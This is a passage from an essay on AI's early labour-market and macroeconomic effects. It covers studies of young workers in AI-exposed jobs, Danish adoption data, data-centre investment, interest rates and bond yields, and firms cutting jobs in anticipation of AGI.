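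The gap shrinks quickly with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records back to 2018. Growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth for people aged 22–25, and 4.8 points lower for people aged 26–30. For older groups, the difference was between −1.4 and +3.1 points. Only the result for the youngest group was statistically significant.

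Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying off more of them. After 2022, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose their jobs. An insurer would produce this pattern if it stopped taking on trainees but kept its experienced claims handlers.

The link between AI and employment also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether Claude does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of use in which Claude does the task. Use in which Claude helps showed no such link for young workers, and it went with slightly faster job growth for people over 40. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates would not obviously affect occupations differently depending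 on how people in them use AI.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

ChatGPT came out eight months after American interest rates began to rise and shortly before technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. A tax change in 2022 also stopped companies from deducting research costs, including software development, in the year they spent the money. Any of these could have reduced hiring in exposed occupations even without AI.

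Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of the alternative explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. If interest rates explained the decline, for example, it should disappear among occupations with similar sensitivity to rates.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap between most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
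| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, which also kept widening after rates stopped rising. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make or build things, so it may miss how expensive borrowing affected technology start-ups.

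To test whether over-hiring or the tax change explained their result, Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations, and then technology firms, from the data. Removing the occupations hardly changed the result, and removing the firms reduced it only slightly. So neither cause can explain why young people lost ground in exposed jobs outside technology. The test cannot rule out either as a cause of the decline in software jobs, because it excludes those jobs.

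Education is harder to dismiss, because controlling for it halves the gap. This could be because something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. If the second explanation is right, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. It is not possible to tell from these data which is right, because in the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% of workers with a degree, which leaves few similar jobs to compare.

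The timing gives some support to AI as a cause. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to that of young workers in the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022. If the decline were only a correction for over-hiring, it should have ended then, but it has continued for more than three years since.

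It is less clear how far the result applies outside ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. I think young people have probably lost ground in exposed white-collar jobs, but 19% is too high for the country as a whole.

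### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that don't better isolates the effect of adoption. For example, two insurers in the same city might face the same interest rates and recruit from the same universities, while only one gives its staff AI. If only the insurer with AI takes on fewer trainees, AI is the likely reason. If both do, the cause is probably something they share.

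*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) makes this kind of comparison in Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and jobs through December 2024, and compared adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's launch.

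Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as in America. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut young workers' jobs more than other workplaces had, or changed whom they hired or let go. The researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours, even though 19% of workers whose employers gave the most support for using AI said it saved them more than an hour a day.

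The study also shows that comparing only the current earnings of chatbot users and non-users would be misleading. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor had encouragement. They already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots did not cause the difference.

The work did change. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other Danish workers, but too few changed occupation to raise average earnings.

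These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adoption drove the early decline in young people's jobs. They are less decisive than they look, because the study compares workplaces with more AI adoption to workplaces with less. Even at workplaces with no AI initiative, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work, and 7% did so daily. Employers could also have cut hiring in anticipation of AI, before they adopted it.

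American evidence suggests the opposite. ADP removes firms' names, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which firms used AI. Instead, they grouped states by how much people there used Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most use, and fell least in the states with the least use. But the states that use Claude most may also be those where technology companies over-hired most, and this comparison did not separate the two.

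The Danish study is better designed, but the American one has newer data. Timing might explain part of the conflict between their results, since AI agents could do far less in 2024 than they can now. But much of the American gap had already opened by the end of 2024, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole conflict.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Among over 12,000 European firms, adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% on average with no loss of jobs in the short run, according to a summary by Kelly Education, a staffing company. Medium and large firms gained most. Firms that invested more in training also had larger gains, as one would expect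 if firms have to reorganise before they benefit from AI. A 4% gain is small compared with the improvements that experiments have found on single tasks, but AI speeds up only some of the tasks in a job.

### Graduates, layoffs and pay in 2026

The summer of 2026 was a good time to look for an effect on graduates, because AI had become more capable and a new class was looking for work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment from June to August with the same months in the previous four years. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump, nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

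Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not searched in the past four weeks, a group the official rate leaves out. Including this group added nearly two percentage points to graduate unemployment, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant rise in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment had risen more in occupations suited to remote work.

This result conflicts with the payroll study less directly than it seems to. When a graduate who wanted to be a programmer takes a job in a shop instead, there is one fewer young programmer, but unemployment does not rise. Also, if AI had been reducing graduate hiring a little each year since 2023, the comparison years would already include part of the effect, and 2026 would not stand out. But the result is evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' chances of finding any job this summer.

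The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment insurance claims from occupations exposed to AI through May 2026. In September, the three-month average for highly exposed occupations fell from about 52,200 new claims to 49,900. Claims did rise after 2022 among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. Claims from many of these groups were still high in May.

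Unemployment claims data would largely miss the change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim benefits. The rise in claims among Californian graduates is harder to reconcile with the payroll data, in which young workers' rate of leaving or losing jobs fell. Hyman and colleagues cover workers of all ages, but only in California, which has a large technology industry. The payroll study covers the whole country but includes only firms that stayed open throughout the study period, so it misses layoffs at firms that closed.

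Studies of pay disagree as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link with exposure. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, reports nearly the opposite: a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations where people use AI heavily, and no effect on employment.

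The payroll study measures the base salaries of full-time workers, without bonuses or overtime, while Edlich and Slok compare 321 whole occupations from 2015 to 2025 by observed AI use. An occupation's average hides what happens to a small group of young workers, so their finding of no change in employment is unsurprising. The wage decline they found is more doubtful as a measure of AI's effect. It was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, but not significant for top earners, although office and technical workers seem to have more use for a chatbot. Comparing occupations over the same years removes the effect of changes common to all of them, but not the effect of a slowdown in low-paid work after unusually strong demand for it during the pandemic.

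### Software development

The effects of AI should appear first in software, because AI can speed up nearly all of a programmer's tasks, coding has dominated the use of Claude, and programmers can start using a new tool without waiting for their company to reorganise. By 2026, young developers' employment had fallen substantially in the payroll data, while experienced developers had fared much better. Young developers' base pay did not fall. For a time after ChatGPT's launch, pay for developers aged 22–25 grew somewhat faster than for older ones, perhaps because firms hired fewer of the lowest-paid beginners, but the gap has since narrowed.

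In Denmark, software developers were among the workers who used chatbots most and reported the largest gains, but by the end of 2024 the earnings of those who adopted chatbots had not changed measurably relative to those of other developers. This estimate is less precise than the one for all 11 occupations together, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

However, the other explanations are also strongest in software, because technology companies over-hired, depended on cheap borrowing, lost a tax deduction and moved to remote work. Customer service is a useful second case, since the tax change hardly affects it. In the same payroll data, employment of young customer service workers has also fallen, while SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that employment of older workers in exposed occupations such as this one held steady or grew. Because the pattern appears in two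 such different jobs, a cause specific to software is less likely to be the whole explanation.

The pace of the decline is harder to explain if AI is the cause. The gap for young workers in all exposed occupations reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or about 0.47 points a month. Over the next 11 months it grew by another four points, or 0.36 a month. AI became far better at coding during those 11 months. Amodei estimates that before then, coding models had sped up even Anthropic's work by only about 5%. If the decline tracked AI's capabilities, it should have accelerated.

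A small gain in productivity could still have a large effect on beginners. Suppose a firm has 100 developers, ten of them under 26, and AI lets it manage with 98. If it cuts the two jobs by not replacing juniors who move on, total employment falls by 2% and junior employment by 20%. Even slightly useful AI tools could therefore account for much of the early gap. But anything else that made firms slightly more cautious about hiring could have the same effect, so we cannot yet tell from software jobs how much of the decline AI caused.

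### What AGI would change

All these studies concern AI that does part of most people's jobs. Small effects from partial automation are poor evidence that full automation would also have small effects, because an employer has much less reason to keep a claims handler once AI does all her tasks.

Experience might also protect workers less after AGI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that older workers have kept their jobs because AI is better at written knowledge than at knowledge gained through practice. They found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on practical knowledge, though they do not claim that this knowledge caused the growth. AGI would also match people at cognitive work that takes years of practice to learn. So far, young people could look for work in less exposed occupations, where jobs for their age group grew by 10%. After AGI, most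 of the less exposed jobs would be physical.

The usual research method would also work less well, because it compares exposed jobs with unexposed ones. If AGI reduced employment by 30% in both groups, such a study would find no effect. The loss would appear in total employment, but so would the effects of interest rates and recessions. Comparing firms that had adopted AGI with firms that had not would still help, as long as adopters did not simply take customers from the others.

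An AGI that its developer used only for its own research would also not show up in these data. It might replace several thousand researchers and programmers at one company, which is too few to notice when government revisions can change the national monthly jobs figure by 57,000.

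## Effects that come before deployment

People act on what they expect, so AGI could change the economy even if nobody outside one company can use it, or if it never arrives. These effects depend on when people expect AGI, not on when it is actually released or adopted.

### Data centres for future customers

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Most of the money is for AI data centres, and the total is nearly three times what it was two years ago, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (2026).

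This spending already contributes to economic growth. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter. The government had first estimated 3.4%, and it raised the figure partly because businesses had invested more in AI and software than it had thought. In the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026).

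AI's share of growth depends on what one counts. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and GDP excludes imports, so the net contribution is smaller than the spending (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Economists at the Dutch bank ING (2026) calculated the share in several ways for the year to the second quarter.

| What counts as AI investment | Share of US growth |
|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction | 50% |
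| Computers and software only | 44% |
| Computers and software, minus net imports | 36% |

ING prefers the last figure and rounds it down to a third, because some of the computers are ordinary office machines. Even a third may overstate what AI has added. Data centres compete with other projects for builders and chips, and *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that investment in other business buildings has fallen since the start of 2025. Without the AI boom, some of those builders would have worked on other projects.

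Rising share prices also add to consumer spending. Americans' financial assets have grown from $109 trillion to $142 trillion since ChatGPT's launch. ING assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which comes to about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. This is probably an overestimate, because it attributes the entire gain to AI.

These effects come largely from expectations, because the companies are building for more customers than they have. If the equipment lasts five years, a 10% return on this year's $730 billion would require them to earn about $190 billion a year from it, after paying for electricity and staff. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, before any costs, was running at $108 billion a year in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because the four companies also use their equipment for search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing. But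 *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) similarly concludes that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending.

Expected AGI explains only part of this. Some of the new capacity meets existing demand, as Anthropic's expensive purchases of short-term computing power show. A company that expected AI to reach ten times as many offices without improving might build nearly as much.

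### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices might show more directly what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They define transformative AI as technology that raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

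Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save, because an extra $1,000 will matter less to her then than it does now. If most people think this way, they lend less and try to borrow more, and the interest rate rises until lending and borrowing match. Someone who expects to be dead in ten years has little reason to save either, so fear of catastrophe also raises the rate. The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

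r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. ρ measures impatience and includes the yearly risk of extinction, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 1%. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stayed at 1% but people expected a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about 7%.

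But investors are not certain about AGI, and a bond's yield reflects the whole period until it matures. The table applies the same assumptions to a ten-year bond. Growth is 1% a year unless AGI raises it to 30%.

| Chance that investors give to 30% growth | Real yield if it would start after five years | Real yield if it would start after nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
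| 20% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 15.7% | 4.6% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds less than one percentage point to a bond's yield, because bondholders value the money most if AGI does not come and they need it. The yield also depends on when growth speeds up, which could be long after a company builds AGI. If AGI arrived in 2027 but took more than ten years to affect growth, the ten-year yield would not change. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence against AGI and fast adoption together than against AGI alone.

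When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, in January 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates on bonds that long would reflect expected growth even if slow adoption delayed it.

The paper supports the link between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-linked bonds and with professional forecasts for 89 countries. Real rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. But the differences in growth were ordinary, so applying the result to growth of 30% a year goes far beyond the evidence. Chow and colleagues also describe exceptions. Greater uncertainty about the future makes people save more, which lowers rates. Rates also might not rise if new products kept extra money as useful as before, or if people cared only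 about being richer than their neighbours.

### What bond markets have done since

In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). In August, real yields on 30-year US bonds reached about 3%, close to an 18-year high, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The ten-year real yield was about 2.9% in early October.

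On the assumptions in the table, a yield of 2.9% would mean investors see slightly more than a 10% chance of explosive growth starting in five years. But this assumes AI is the only reason for a yield above 2%. The same yield reached 4% during the dot-com boom, when investors were hopeful about the internet.

Analysts disagree about how much of the recent rise in US Treasury yields AI explains. ING's strategists attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to expected productivity gains, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Expected gains from AI would therefore account for about 14% of the rise. Most of the rest of AI's share comes from borrowing by technology companies, which pushes up yields by increasing the supply of bonds. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, quoted in Yasmin's *Bond market may be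 pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026), also thinks yields may reflect an expected productivity boom.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, rather than AI, for pushing up long-term yields. AI shares fell sharply after the American midterm elections in November, as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. Brooks argues that if AI had been pushing up yields, they should have fallen along with the shares, but they hardly moved. The test is sensible but covers only one week. The government also reported far more new jobs that week than economists had expected, which usually raises yields and could have offset a fall.

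*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) uses a larger sample, examining how US bond yields moved around the time of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that coincided with the Metaculus forecast for general AI moving earlier. The result held up when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three releases or allowed for other economic news.

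This is the opposite of what the simple argument predicts. Under the Ramsey rule, good news about AI would have to make investors expect slower growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Economists have proposed other explanations:

- AGI might enrich shareholders while workers lose their wages. Workers who feared this would buy safe bonds and push yields down during a boom. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
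- Wealthy households save much of what they earn, so they might put some of their gains from AI into bonds.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax, which would make American government debt safer. KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank, sets out this argument.

Andrews and Farboodi also cite a study by Björkegren that found yields fell when companies released closed models but rose when they released open-weight ones. This pattern would make sense if investors expect closed models to benefit mainly shareholders, though other explanations are possible.

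In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough, the opposite of the result in his later model. Since belief in AGI could move yields in either direction, yields are a poor guide to its date. The pattern around model releases better supports the weaker claim that investors take large effects from AI seriously enough to change what they pay for government bonds.

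### Cutting jobs for what AI might do

Hiring a trainee is an investment too. Suppose a new claims handler costs the insurer $60,000 more than she produces in her first year, then produces $20,000 more than she costs in each of the next five. The insurer gains $40,000. If AI takes over the job after two of those five years, the insurer loses $20,000. On these invented figures, the insurer should stop hiring only if it thinks the chance of AI taking over that early is above two thirds. In practice it might stop at a lower probability, because it can pause hiring for a year and see what happens.

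There is direct evidence that companies act on such expectations. In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) report a December 2025 survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which executives described cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon do. Tom's Hardware reports that the vast majority of the changes they had made because of AI were based on its expected potential. After another survey, of finance chiefs, one of the researchers called productivity gains from AI more of a wish than a fact, according to Fortune (2026).

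Layoff announcements are less reliable evidence. By August, American employers had cited AI in 112,713 announced job cuts, 24% of the total, according to figures from the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, quoted by ING. The firm warns that mentioning AI can please investors. In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers reported by People Matters, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining cuts because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to a tight budget. Some companies that are short of money may therefore say they are cutting jobs to prepare for AI.

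Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that only 9% of chief executives at large American companies planned to cut jobs because of AI this year, while 55% expected AI to increase their hiring. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* describes a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99% of executives expected AI and automation to bring at least some job cuts within two years. The two results can both be right because the surveys asked different questions, and a company can hire this year and still expect to lose a few jobs next year.

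Employment weakened for young Danes in exposed occupations whether or not their workplaces had adopted AI. One possible reason is that employers anticipated AI's effects. But managers who encourage AI at work probably expect more from it, so if anticipation were the reason, they should have cut hiring somewhat more than other managers, and they had not.

### Choosing a career in mathematics

Students and young researchers have to plan further ahead than most employers. In February, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed a letter asking whether science would still be interesting to pursue. It quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had not seen AI produce a genuinely new idea. The blogger warned that the state of the art could change quickly. A few months earlier, the blogger would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem, but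 by February that was no longer true. A doctorate takes about five years, so a student deciding whether to start one has to rely more on a forecast than on what AI can do today.

### Politics and public opinion

Most workers expect AI to eliminate jobs rather than create them, according to IBTimes UK's *New Survey Reveals Most Workers Expect AI to Eliminate Jobs*. Few can be speaking from experience, since labour-market studies have found only small job losses so far, concentrated among the young. Some employees also suspect that companies talk about AI tools as a way to prepare for layoffs. This suspicion has some basis, because many executives have said they are cutting jobs in anticipation of AI.

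Governments have reacted to what models can do as well as to predictions. The American order in June on testing unreleased models was a response to hacking abilities that some models already had, and it came before those abilities were widely used. Proposals to slow AI development before AI can automate its own research are based much more on forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project.

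Data centres fall between the two. Companies build them because of forecasts, but the buildings need land, electricity and construction workers now, so a town that objects to one is reacting to something real. Investors sold AI shares in November because they expected stricter rules, before any had passed.

Expectations about AI may affect some people without their realizing it. If AI investment has raised interest rates even a little, it has made mortgages more expensive. American housing construction shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, and Baker blames high interest rates. Competition for builders may also have contributed, since he reports that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers.

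### Acting on the wrong date

If AGI or its customers come later than investors expect, growth could weaken even without a crash, because investment adds to growth only when it rises. If the four companies spent $730 billion again next year, they would build as many data centres as this year but add nothing to growth. If they halved their spending, the cut would equal about 1.1% of American GDP, although much of it would fall on imports and foreign sites.

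The companies also depend increasingly on lenders. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Unlike a company that builds data centres from its profits, one that borrows the money has to pay interest even if customers arrive late.

Employers who cut jobs too early may gain little. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80% reported reducing their workforce, but Angelo (2026) writes that the cuts were not linked to higher returns. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) argue that layoffs attributed to AI cancel out the expected productivity gain because they turn the remaining staff against the technology. The evidence is suggestive, but companies that lay people off are often already in trouble, which could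 also explain unhappy staff and poor results.

The damage from a longer hiring freeze appears only later. Suppose an insurer needs ten new claims handlers a year to replace those who retire, but trains none from 2026 to 2030 because it expects AGI. If AGI has not arrived by 2031, the insurer will be fifty handlers short. It can restart training within months, but the new handlers will not have five years' experience until at least 2036.

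Ignoring the forecasts can also be a mistake. A student who does so may finish a long degree just as AI takes over the work it prepared her for. A government that waits for job losses to appear in official statistics may have years to respond if adoption is slow, but only months if *AI 2027* is right. Plans that are easy to change, such as delaying a hire for a year, require much less confidence in a date than abandoning a career or borrowing billions of dollars.
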